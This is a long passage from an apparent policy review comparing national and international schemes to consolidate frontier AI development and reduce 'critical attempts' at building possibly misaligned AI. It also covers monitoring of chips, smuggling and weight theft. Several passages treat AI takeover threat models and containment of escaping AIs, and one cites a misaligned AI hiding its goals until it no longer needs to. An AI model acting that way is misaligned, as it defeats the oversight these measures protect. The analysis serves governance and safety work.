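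### Racing at home and with China

Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, but Hadshar and Davidson's essay for Forethought considers how a single Western project would affect racing, both within the West and with China.

A single national project would probably reduce racing among domestic companies, though perhaps not by much if regulation would otherwise have restrained them. It would also lose some benefits of rivalry, because competing companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research partly to appear more responsible than their competitors.

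In the competition between countries, the benefit of a single project depends largely on whether pooling lengthens the American lead enough to allow a pause between human-level AI and superintelligence. Suppose separate American companies would reach the critical level in 24 months and Chinese companies in 31, matching the average seven-month gap. If pooling chips cut the American time by a quarter, to 18 months, the lead would grow to 13 months. The project could then spend six months on extra tests and still be seven months ahead.

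But China might centralise too. If it also cut its time by a quarter, it would reach the critical level after about 23 months. The American lead would then be about five months, shorter than before, and both countries would reach that level sooner. China's chips are divided among ten developers, so it may gain at least as much from pooling them. Hadshar and Davidson add that China might try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, or try harder to steal American models.

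They also think a government that has justified a project by the need to beat China will find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, even if its lead is longer. For example, a programme "dedicated to racing", as the commission puts it, would fail by its own standard if it paused.

Hadshar and Davidson therefore doubt that centralising would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. They name several ways they could be wrong, including that China may not have enough chips to respond. Export controls seem to have widened the chip gap, which makes this more plausible than when they wrote. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and say that a higher estimate could change their conclusion. In the example with 20 developers, though, the benefit of fewer attempts disappears if the extra racing raises the risk of each of the 12 remaining attempts from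 5% to just over 8%.

Aschenbrenner thinks a government project is inevitable and should start early. Hadshar and Davidson agree that an early start would be better if centralisation were certain, but they don't think it is. Rising costs favour fewer projects but may still leave more than one, because two projects can split the market and still make a profit if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. Governments can also protect their security interests through contracts with several companies, as they do with weapons makers.

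### Seven safety features for a national project

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a national project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether one is likely or desirable. She proposes seven safety features, drawn from semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance and from existing practice in nuclear regulation, intelligence and industry. She doesn't say how many experts she interviewed or where they disagreed, so her list consists of informed but untested proposals.

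| Feature | What the project would do | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Report regularly, after set increases in compute and when a listed ability appears; protect staff who dissent | Leaders hear of a danger too late, or staff are afraid to mention it |
| Pause protocols | Let technical staff halt a training run; require evidence of safety before each new stage | Work continues because nobody present has the authority to stop it |
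| Board oversight | Give a board of technical experts legal power to block training or internal use | Leaders overrule warnings or do not understand them |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Check whether safety methods work; have a separate team estimate the chance of catastrophe | A method only appears to work, or managers play down the risk |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals and plan for crises such as a threat of war, a stolen model or a coup | Leaders race against a rival they have overestimated, or improvise in an emergency |
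| Verification project | Develop ways to check that other countries obey a treaty | Countries want to stop but cannot trust one another |
| Automated research plan | Limit how much authority AI researchers have and how far they speed up the work | Research moves too fast for people to supervise |

The pause protocol is the most detailed. A staff member who suspected an extreme and imminent risk would go to one designated colleague, who could stop the run. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Staff might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and a longer halt would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any line worker can pull a cord to stop production.

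The board would also vote before each training run, after pre-training, before internal use and before giving the model access to more systems. Approval would require a supermajority and a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptably low. The vote before training would work like a training licence inside the project, so it could directly reduce the number of attempts. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that researchers cannot yet make a full safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025. If the project followed its own rules, it would probably have to pause, and she thinks it should be prepared to.

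A monopoly can adopt strict stopping rules without losing ground to a less careful domestic competitor. But the board's independence would matter a great deal, since the president would probably have started the project to win a race. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the way the United States appoints the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates its members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three of the five can belong to one party. The Energy Department can reject that board's advice, so she wants Congress to make the new board's decisions binding.

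### How far the Manhattan Project analogy holds

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for these plans. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026). In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray, though she finds some use in them.

Gibbons begins with command and control. The American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can likewise make a decision that eventually harms millions of people. The comparison usefully shows how much depends on one person. It also weakens Aschenbrenner's argument that the government's chain of command makes it a safer owner, because for nuclear weapons that chain ends with a single person. Polls that Gibbons cites find that this arrangement makes most Americans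 uncomfortable.

Gibbons also points out that a nuclear weapon kills directly, while a released AI model does harm when people misuse it, and that nuclear policy has no equivalent to releasing a powerful general tool to the public. This is a strong objection to using nuclear policy as a guide to misuse. It matters less for a critical attempt, since a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe before its release and without anyone misusing it.

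The Manhattan Project faced one danger that resembled a critical attempt. Some of its physicists feared that the first test, in 1945, might ignite the atmosphere. They could calculate from known physics that this was extremely unlikely, but no one can yet make a comparable calculation about a misaligned AI. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several of the project's scientists later blamed its haste on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. An AI project could make the same mistake about China, and she thinks Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress before.

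The history also gives little reason to hope that one national project would prevent attempts elsewhere. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans. The American government also had almost no private bomb industry to absorb when it started, while an AI project would have to take over companies with their own models, investors and customers.

The analogy works better for materials. A nuclear explosion and a large language model both require finite physical inputs, so a government can try to control uranium or chips (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). But an inspector can tell power station fuel from bomb material by measuring how enriched the uranium is, whereas chips bear no physical trace of whether they have run a permitted program or trained a forbidden model.

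## Joint international projects and agreements

An American national project would leave out 11 frontier developers, ten of them Chinese. Getting close to a single critical attempt would therefore require an agreement between governments, and talks have barely begun. In May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). That summer the United Nations convened all 193 member states to discuss AI governance, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart.

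Researchers have produced several detailed designs for joint projects and agreements. The designs differ on which countries should belong, who may still train frontier models, who decides, and how many critical attempts should remain.

### One institution and a ban on everyone else

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single secure facility as the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully train advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above about 10^24 operations and enforce the ban through cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' runs. The limit is strict by today's standards, since Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, which trails the best models, took about 11 times as much compute to train.

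MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as the largest of the day, and redesign them so that researchers could understand them and limit what they do. After proving these models safe, it would move on to slightly more capable ones. If it could not prove them safe, it would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, and its scientists would sign non-compete clauses to prevent them from leaving to found new developers, as people at Google and OpenAI have done.

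The United States and China could lead the project, but any country could join the ban and share the benefits. Far fewer countries would take part in the most advanced research, because each additional participant could leak it.

Hausenloy and colleagues admit that better algorithms would force MAGIC to keep lowering its compute limit. They also admit that a single centre might make slower progress on safety than many competing groups, so they suggest a variant with fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This variant would be harder to secure and could bring back several of the attempts MAGIC was meant to remove. They do not address whether governments would agree to the ban.

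### Starting with allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes starting with countries that already cooperate. An international agency would check each country's AI regulation, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. The United States, its allies and private companies would then train frontier models together. Access to chips would be the main reason to join.

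The partnership would begin with a pilot and grow in stages. It would absorb the remaining projects only in its fourth phase and seek agreements with adversaries in its fifth, so it could add a critical attempt in its early years. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, which may be too slow if critical attempts are close.

Belfield also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger training runs, which only five to ten very rich companies could afford. He accepts that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly. Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations, which suggests that algorithms are improving in this way. Chips are still a useful point of control, because many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, while the nuclear goods under export control have between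 six and 59 manufacturers each.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives a more exact plan for a project of democracies. It tentatively favours such a project, unlike Hadshar and Davidson's essay for the same organisation. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to do the project's work.

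The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. The proposal's examples of major decisions do not include starting a training run, so the United States could apparently begin a critical attempt without its partners' consent. The partners could still stop it, because the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six founders would have to agree to unlock it.

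None of the 20 frontier developers counted earlier is based in the eight other founding countries, so including those countries would not reduce the number of developers any further than an American national project would. They would mainly contribute influence over the chip supply, along with money, researchers and some restraint on American power.

The project would reward other countries that stopped frontier training with cheap access to its models, a share of its equity and a promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that continued training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade. China could join, but not as a founder.

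The project would train models perhaps three or ten times larger than companies otherwise would, so AGI would probably arrive sooner. The author accepts this in return for a lead long enough to pause at dangerous moments, even if only for a few months at a time. A national project makes the same trade-off, and either would fail if China responded by speeding up.

### A new developer for the middle powers

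*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes that countries other than the United States and China pool their chips, researchers and data to build frontier models together. This would raise the number of developers from 20 to 21, unless the partnership absorbed France's Mistral. If each developer made one independent attempt with a 5% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would rise from 64% to 66%.

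The main argument for the blueprint is sovereignty. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Countries that rely on foreign models could lose access to them or have their data stolen, while those that avoid them could fall behind economically and militarily. The fear of losing access was reasonable. Seven months after they published this argument, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to shut off two models for customers everywhere.

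They think the plan is feasible because the European Union intends to build five sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The partnership would focus on reliable models for industries that need to trust their tools. This might make its attempt safer than most, but it would still aim to reach the frontier and perhaps pass it.

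An extra developer could even lead to fewer attempts later. Abecassis and colleagues expect that frontier models would strengthen these countries' position in future negotiations. Forethought lists a threat to build an "Airbus for AGI" among the ways allies could push the United States into a joint project. In the 5% example, the newcomer would offset its own risk if its influence lowered everyone else's to about 4.75%. But if the United States ignored the threat, the world would just have one more developer.

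### Many developers under one ceiling

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended badly, and its readers included Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Plan A is a year-by-year story about what the group thinks governments should do. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

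In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments take control of the supply of AI chips and move nearly all existing ones into data centres that both sides can inspect, rather than building a joint developer. *A short summary of AI 2040* adds that all training stops for a time while they negotiate.

Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba then resume training, but none may exceed a shared capability ceiling. The governments raise the ceiling together until the mid-2030s, then hold it at the level of the best human experts while AIs at that level work on alignment. Companies must publish their training methods, but not the trained models.

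Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, says in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that he wants companies in many countries to catch up with the leaders because he thinks a monopoly on AI would be terrible. Plan A would therefore probably increase the number of frontier developers. It would limit critical attempts through the ceiling, which could stay in place indefinitely if nobody solved alignment.

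This works only if the ceiling is below the critical level. Expert-level AIs might not be aligned, so Plan A relies on guarded data centres to contain them. If such an AI could escape and take over, every company that trained one would be making a critical attempt, and Plan A would allow more of these attempts than a merger would. The story also includes a clear critical attempt around 2040, when governments give AIs the final say over nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt the plan.

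There is much less detail on how governments would settle disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is safe but American regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until both countries ban it. More generally, countries ban whatever a majority, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers unsafe.

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an agreement should replace this kind of contest with rules. Any tiebreaker that suited Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing, and vice versa. Kokotajlo replied that open research and case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present situation, and invited critics to suggest something better. One simple improvement would be to keep the ceiling where it is unless both governments agree to raise it, so that a disagreement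 between them would not permit a new attempt.

Regulators might also move too slowly. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training method. In this scenario, the American regulator has only 200 staff and several other disputes to handle, and European and American companies have probably copied the method before its talks with the Indian regulators make progress. The commenter doubted that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. If so, the governments would struggle to hold the ceiling for as long as the plan requires.

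### No attempts until safety is established

Aaron Scher, who made the urn argument, also co-wrote a proposal that would allow no critical attempts for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need official approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models.

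Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At the chip speed assumed earlier for Inkling, 16 chips would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and five years to perform 10^24, so a small unmonitored cluster could break the approval rule fairly quickly, but not the main ban.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Without this ban, the compute limit would soon stop working. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, a training run of 10^24 operations could match today's runs of 10^26 in about two and a half years. At the threefold rate they use, it would take about four years. They think inspectors could enforce the ban partly by interviewing the people able to do such research, who probably number in the thousands or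 tens of thousands.

The ban could last for decades. The conditions for lifting it might include a long record of solving alignment problems, broad agreement that the methods work, and a development project that the whole world could monitor. The proposal by Scher and colleagues might therefore lead to an institution similar to MAGIC, but only after researchers had learned how to run it safely.

They acknowledge that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. It also lacks political support. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable.

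The table shows how many of today's developers would remain under each design if governments carried it out as written.

| Design | Members | Who may train frontier models | Who decides | Developers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Open to all countries | MAGIC only | Member states | 1, or up to 9 in the variant |
| Belfield's partnership | United States and allies | The partnership, and countries outside it | The partners, led by the United States | 11 if France joins, until rivals agree to stop |
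| Forethought's project | Nine founders, others by invitation | The project, and countries that refuse its terms | Mostly the United States | 12, or 1 if every other country stops |
| Oxford blueprint | Middle powers | Everyone who does now, plus the partnership | The partners, for their own project | 21 |
| Plan A | United States and China, then others | Any company, up to the ceiling | The two governments, by bargaining | 20 or more |
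| Scher and colleagues' agreement | United States and China, then all countries | Nobody | A council led by the two governments | 0 until the ban ends |

### Whether an exempt institution would be any safer

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a draft ban on large training runs. An earlier policy paper, *Taking control* (2023), combined a compute cap with an exemption for MAGIC, but the draft treaty did not mention an exemption. A commenter on *International treaty for global compute caps* thought adding the exemption would be a very bad idea.

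The commenter argued that the world needs a cap because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and an international institution knows no more than OpenAI or the US military. Guards and locked doors would not hold an AI capable of taking over. Countries would want to exceed the cap for their own projects if it were low enough that doing so was clearly safe, and if exceeding it might be dangerous, the same danger would apply to MAGIC. Governments might also accept a rule that nobody may build such a system, but would be less willing to let somebody else build it.

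MAGIC's supporters can answer that the institution does not have to build anything soon. With everybody else under the cap, it would have no rival to beat, so it could study weaker models for years and stop if it found a problem. A company that did this would lose its customers to a competitor.

The simple formula partly supports this answer. At a 5% risk per attempt, one attempt by MAGIC would be much safer than one by each of 20 developers, even if MAGIC were no more careful than they are. But at a 95% risk, MAGIC's one attempt would probably kill everyone, and the commenter seems to have a similar risk in mind.

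Waiting lowers the risk of an attempt only if researchers can learn enough in the meantime. Kokotajlo warns that a capable misaligned AI might hide its goals until it no longer needed to. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects people who use AIs to research alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would probably be to back off, but that people would be unlikely to listen. Even so, he sees some chance that Plan A would produce evidence that persuaded leaders to stop altogether.

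If MAGIC followed its own rule, it would make no critical attempts at present, because nobody can prove that such a system is safe. It would resemble the ban that Scher and colleagues propose, except that it would already have the chips, the staff and governments waiting for results. Those governments might press it to accept weaker proof. Scher and colleagues avoid this pressure by delaying the institution, but this would leave alignment researchers without stronger models to study. The commenter's objection is therefore most serious for projects that plan to build soon, such as Forethought's, and weaker for those that can wait.

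### Bargains over membership, vetoes and benefits

An agreement without China is easier to reach, but it leaves half of today's frontier developers free to continue. Forethought's proposal leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make Chinese membership more likely, even though Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips.

Including China as an equal would require the United States to give up some of its advantage. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points out that under Plan A the American share of the world's AI compute would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. China would also learn the leading companies' methods. Yet Plan A's critics doubt that China would accept the plan's intrusive inspections if it expected to catch up anyway. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*,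 Friedman objects that Plan A simply assumes the political change it needs. He reports that the plan's own estimate of the chance of that change is only 3–15%.

MAGIC's compromise, in which many countries join the ban but access to the research is limited, seems the most sensible. The number of attempts depends on who obeys the ban, and a country can obey it without sending scientists to the laboratory.

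Powerful countries usually want more votes than others. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, the International Seabed Authority, which lacks weighted voting, failed to bring in the United States. ITER, the international fusion project, gives the European Union 45% of the votes and other members about 10% each, but also has a unanimity rule. Requiring unanimity to start a critical attempt would be useful, because any worried member could prevent it, but requiring it to stop one would be dangerous, because a single member could keep the attempt going. Forethought's kill switches make stopping easy, but its voting rule seems to make starting easy too. Adding large training runs to the list of major decisions would fix that.

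The benefits that persuade countries to join can also make them less willing to wait. A government that gave up its own AI industry for a share in the project's profits would want the project to produce something. Hausenloy and colleagues reduce this pressure by having MAGIC start with narrow scientific tools, such as systems for medical research, whose results it could share at almost no cost. Scher and colleagues leave existing AI in use and would offer members access to computing for permitted purposes. Both approaches give countries benefits before anyone makes a critical attempt. Forethought's project also offers access to existing models, but the equity it promises would be worth most if the project succeeded in building AGI, so its members would have a financial reason to go ahead with an attempt.

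## Foreign, covert and illicit attempts outside the regime

A law or an agreement reduces only the attempts of developers who obey it. Suppose seven developers would each make one critical attempt, each with an independent 5% risk of catastrophe, and a consolidation regime covers five of them. Without the regime, the total risk is 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30%. If the five merge and make one attempt, three attempts remain and the risk falls to about 14%. It would fall to 5% only if the two developers outside the regime made no attempt.

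The outsiders alone carry a risk of just under 10%, so the total risk could not fall below that even if the merged project never made an attempt. If the merger alarmed the outsiders into hurrying, and the risk of each of their attempts rose from 5% to about 14%, the total would return to 30%, which would cancel the benefit of the merger.

Some developers would be outside the regime because their government never joined. Others might work in secret for a government that did join, or break the law of the country they work in.

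### States that do not join

If China stayed outside the regime, how soon its ten frontier developers could follow an American critical attempt would depend on how far behind they are. Measurements of that gap from 2026 differ.

The newest ranking comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines models' scores on many tests. 祁 (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 62 each. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is twelfth with 47. It came fourth under the previous version of the ranking, which Artificial Analysis revised in late October by adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more unpublished questions. 祁 thinks the new version is fairer because it tests whether a model can do long, difficult work by itself.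 The new version also seems a better guide to critical attempts, since a model would probably need that ability to take over.

In April, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). Three months later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at the narrow skill of front-end coding (programming what users see on a screen). CAISI also compared Kimi K3 with American models, but its estimate of the model's hacking ability was less certain than its other estimates because it relied on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. In July, CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release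 but still behind the American frontier.

In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put the AI gap between China and the US at around 3%, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). This percentage is hard to interpret because a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability when the best models answer nearly every question correctly.

Seven to nine months still seems the best estimate of the gap, since CAISI's figure for DeepSeek falls between Epoch AI's average of seven and Ahmed's upper figure of nine. The new Artificial Analysis scores suggest that the gap is growing, but nobody can convert 18 points on that scale into months.

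The gap might grow further if the American developers merged and kept their methods secret. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, argues in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. 祁 adds that American companies are already trying to stop their abilities from spreading, which forces followers to rely more on their own chips, data and methods.

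Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, a developer in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

China's membership would therefore reduce the number of attempts by far the most. In the earlier example, the total risk was 46% with an American national project alone. If China joined that project and only Mistral stayed outside, two attempts would remain and the risk would be about 10%. New outsiders could still appear later as costs fall.

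### What a hidden project would need

A government could also sign an agreement and then train a forbidden model in secret. Other governments can look mainly for the chips such a project needs.

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run typically achieves about 40% of that. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes

10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

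This is about 2.9 million chip-days. The table shows how long the run would take with different numbers of chips. It assumes each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power.

| H100 chips | Time for 10^26 operations | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 years | 3 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 14 megawatts |
| 32,000 | 90 days | 45 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |

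An H100 costs $40,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. At that price, 10,000 of them would cost $400 million, which many governments could afford.

Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, a capability that now takes 10,000 chips running for 290 days would take about 1,700 chips running for as long next year, and about 280 the year after. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models already needed fewer chips than the table implies.

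Ordinary phones and computers are not yet a practical substitute for AI chips. The largest training run so far on scattered machines reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and even it used AI chips. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's estimate that a frontier run would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could assemble secretly.

### What inspectors could detect

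Sales records are the best place to start tracing advanced AI chips, because few companies make them. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that about 99% of the world's AI compute is in data centres large enough for governments to declare. Plan A estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing chips by combining customer records with a search for the largest sites, according to Astral Codex Ten.

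Records can also show that chips are missing. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) includes the difference of 50,000 among the chips that smugglers may have taken to China. The discrepancy does not prove that any of them reached China, but it helped investigators decide where to ask questions.

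Electricity use gives a second, independent clue. A training cluster draws a lot of power day and night, and grid operators can compare large loads with the list of declared data centres. Other kinds of data centre and some factories have similar loads, so an unexplained load justifies an inspection but does not show what is inside the building.

Satellites can photograph new buildings, substations and cooling equipment. They are most useful for the largest data centres, some of which cover as much ground as a small city and use the full output of a power station. Neither photographs nor power readings can show what the chips are calculating.

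Informants can expose a secret project. It needs researchers, engineers and managers, and any of them might tell a foreign government what the project is for. Scher and colleagues would combine whistleblowers with challenge inspections, in which officials visit a suspicious site at another government's request.

These methods are much more likely to expose a hidden project when used together. If sales records, power readings, satellite images and informants each had an independent 30% chance of exposing one in a given year, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76%. The 30% figure is invented, and a government that managed to mislead one kind of inspector might mislead others too.

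A government might also cheat by using chips it had declared. To catch this, inspectors would need equipment in known data centres that can detect whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that this equipment would cost a few billion dollars initially, then 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre. Astral Codex Ten expects it to take another year or two to be ready.

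Inspectors would have to check a country's claims without learning its secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) therefore calls for methods that are both confidential and trusted, and argues that they could help prevent an arms race. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that governments are much more willing to accept rules they can check, so such methods may also make an agreement possible.

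### How long tracking would work

If governments traced 98.5% of AI chips, that alone would not stop a hidden training run of today's size. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had the equivalent of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. The untraced 1.5% would be about 330,000, enough to finish a run of 10^26 operations in nine days if one project had them all.

Plan A relies instead on the hidden project being slow. Developers need compute for experiments as well as for the final run, and the project would have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the agreement. Plan A calculates that the project would need more than ten years to build an AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage.

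A commenter presenting the plan's modelling on Zvi Mowshowitz's post about Plan A gave about a 10% chance that a hidden project would build AI matching top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the agreement would collapse or seriously weaken by then.

If these estimates are right, hidden projects add much less risk than states that refuse to join. Suppose a critical attempt carries a 5% risk. A hidden project with a 10% chance of making one adds about half a percentage point to the total risk, while a state that refuses to join and is certain to make one adds up to five points. The difference shrinks if secrecy makes the hidden attempt more dangerous, which is plausible because few people could question the project's decisions. If its attempt carried a 50% risk, the hidden project would also add about five points.

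Tracking will also work only for a limited time, because chips and algorithms improve every year. Once an ordinary university's computers can train a dangerous model, inspectors will have too many machines to watch. Plan A aims to be finished before then and expects to have at most a few decades.

backslashN notes that Plan A would make new algorithms public on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs suggests that smaller clusters may be enough. If so, the pause would be shorter, though nobody has yet worked out by how many years.

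### Smuggled chips

Export controls partly test how well governments can track chips. The United States has banned sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have still delivered large numbers of them.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute, and about as much as the American developer xAI had at the time. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, generally legally.

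Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It first used indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or left legal channels. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth. After allowing for false allegations, failed deliveries and undetected smuggling, Epoch AI arrived at about 530,000. It then estimated the trade inside China from the number of sellers and the size of their deals, and arrived at about 700,000.

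The largest unknown is what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Investigators have since disrupted several large smuggling operations. In January 2026 the United States also began requiring chipmakers to check the identity of their customers and their customers' customers, according to Astral Codex Ten. It is too early to know how much difference this has made.

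These figures probably overstate what would leak from a regime that included China. Selling the banned chips is legal in China, so American officials have been trying to stop a trade that operates fairly openly there. If both governments wanted to stop it, smugglers would have far fewer places to sell. The figures are a reasonable guide for a regime of only the United States and its allies.

Smuggled chips do not necessarily create new developers. Epoch AI did not trace the chips to their final users, and one reported buyer made electrical appliances. If most of the chips went to China's known frontier developers, smuggling has made those developers' attempts more likely, or earlier, without increasing the number of developers.

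A small illicit developer would struggle to buy enough chips for a frontier run. Sellers told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips, and one described an order of 2,000. With 300 H100s, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 26 years. But if algorithms became six times more efficient each year for two years, a developer with 2,000 chips could then reach the same capability in about 40 days. Better algorithms could therefore turn buyers who are harmless today into possible frontier developers, and inspectors would have to track much smaller orders.

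### Stolen weights

A thief can skip training by copying a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The thief then needs only enough chips to run the model, so a compute threshold offers no protection.

A stolen copy of a model is not quite the same as a new attempt. If the original is aligned, an exact copy should be too, and it adds little risk until the thief retrains it or uses it to build something stronger. A copy of a misaligned model is more dangerous, because the developer might have guarded the original closely and the thief may not take comparable precautions.

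There is much less public evidence of weight theft than of chip smuggling. The best-known case is the 2023 leak of Meta's first LLaMA model. About a week after Meta shared the weights with approved researchers, somebody posted them publicly online. The model was far below the critical level, but nobody could take back the copies.

Merging developers has mixed effects on theft. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and probably the government's best protection, as Forethought notes. It could also impose rules that a company's staff might refuse. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that after Edward Snowden's leaks, the US National Security Agency began monitoring all employees for unusual behaviour and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. Under Plan A, data centres would have connections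 so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards would search everyone for storage drives. These measures, meant to contain AIs, would also stop many thieves.

However, a single project would be the most valuable target in the world, and foreign governments might attack it harder and sooner, before its defences were ready. It might also be larger than the companies it replaced, with more buildings and employees to protect. *America's Superintelligence Project* treats hardware supply, software supply, energy, personnel and cybersecurity as separate security problems, and most of these grow with the size of a project. Strict security also failed at the Manhattan Project, where Soviet spies obtained the bomb's design even though staff at Los Alamos were kept in an isolated community.

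In Scher's invented example, having three projects instead of one raises a thief's chance of at least one success from 50% to 70%. Three projects would be as safe from theft as one only if security kept the thief's chance of success against each to about 21%. Real companies also differ in how well they protect their models, and a thief can target the least protected.

In this example, merging would bring no benefit if it made the thief try harder and raised the thief's chance of success against the single project from 50% to 70%. A government could also demand strong security from several companies without merging them, and it would have good reason to if it wanted to keep their models from China.

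Forethought concludes that the overall effect is unclear, but that a merger is more likely to stop ordinary thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to steal a well-guarded model and would want it even more. This seems right, so a merger might prevent some attempts by criminals and smaller states but do little about China, the most capable outsider.

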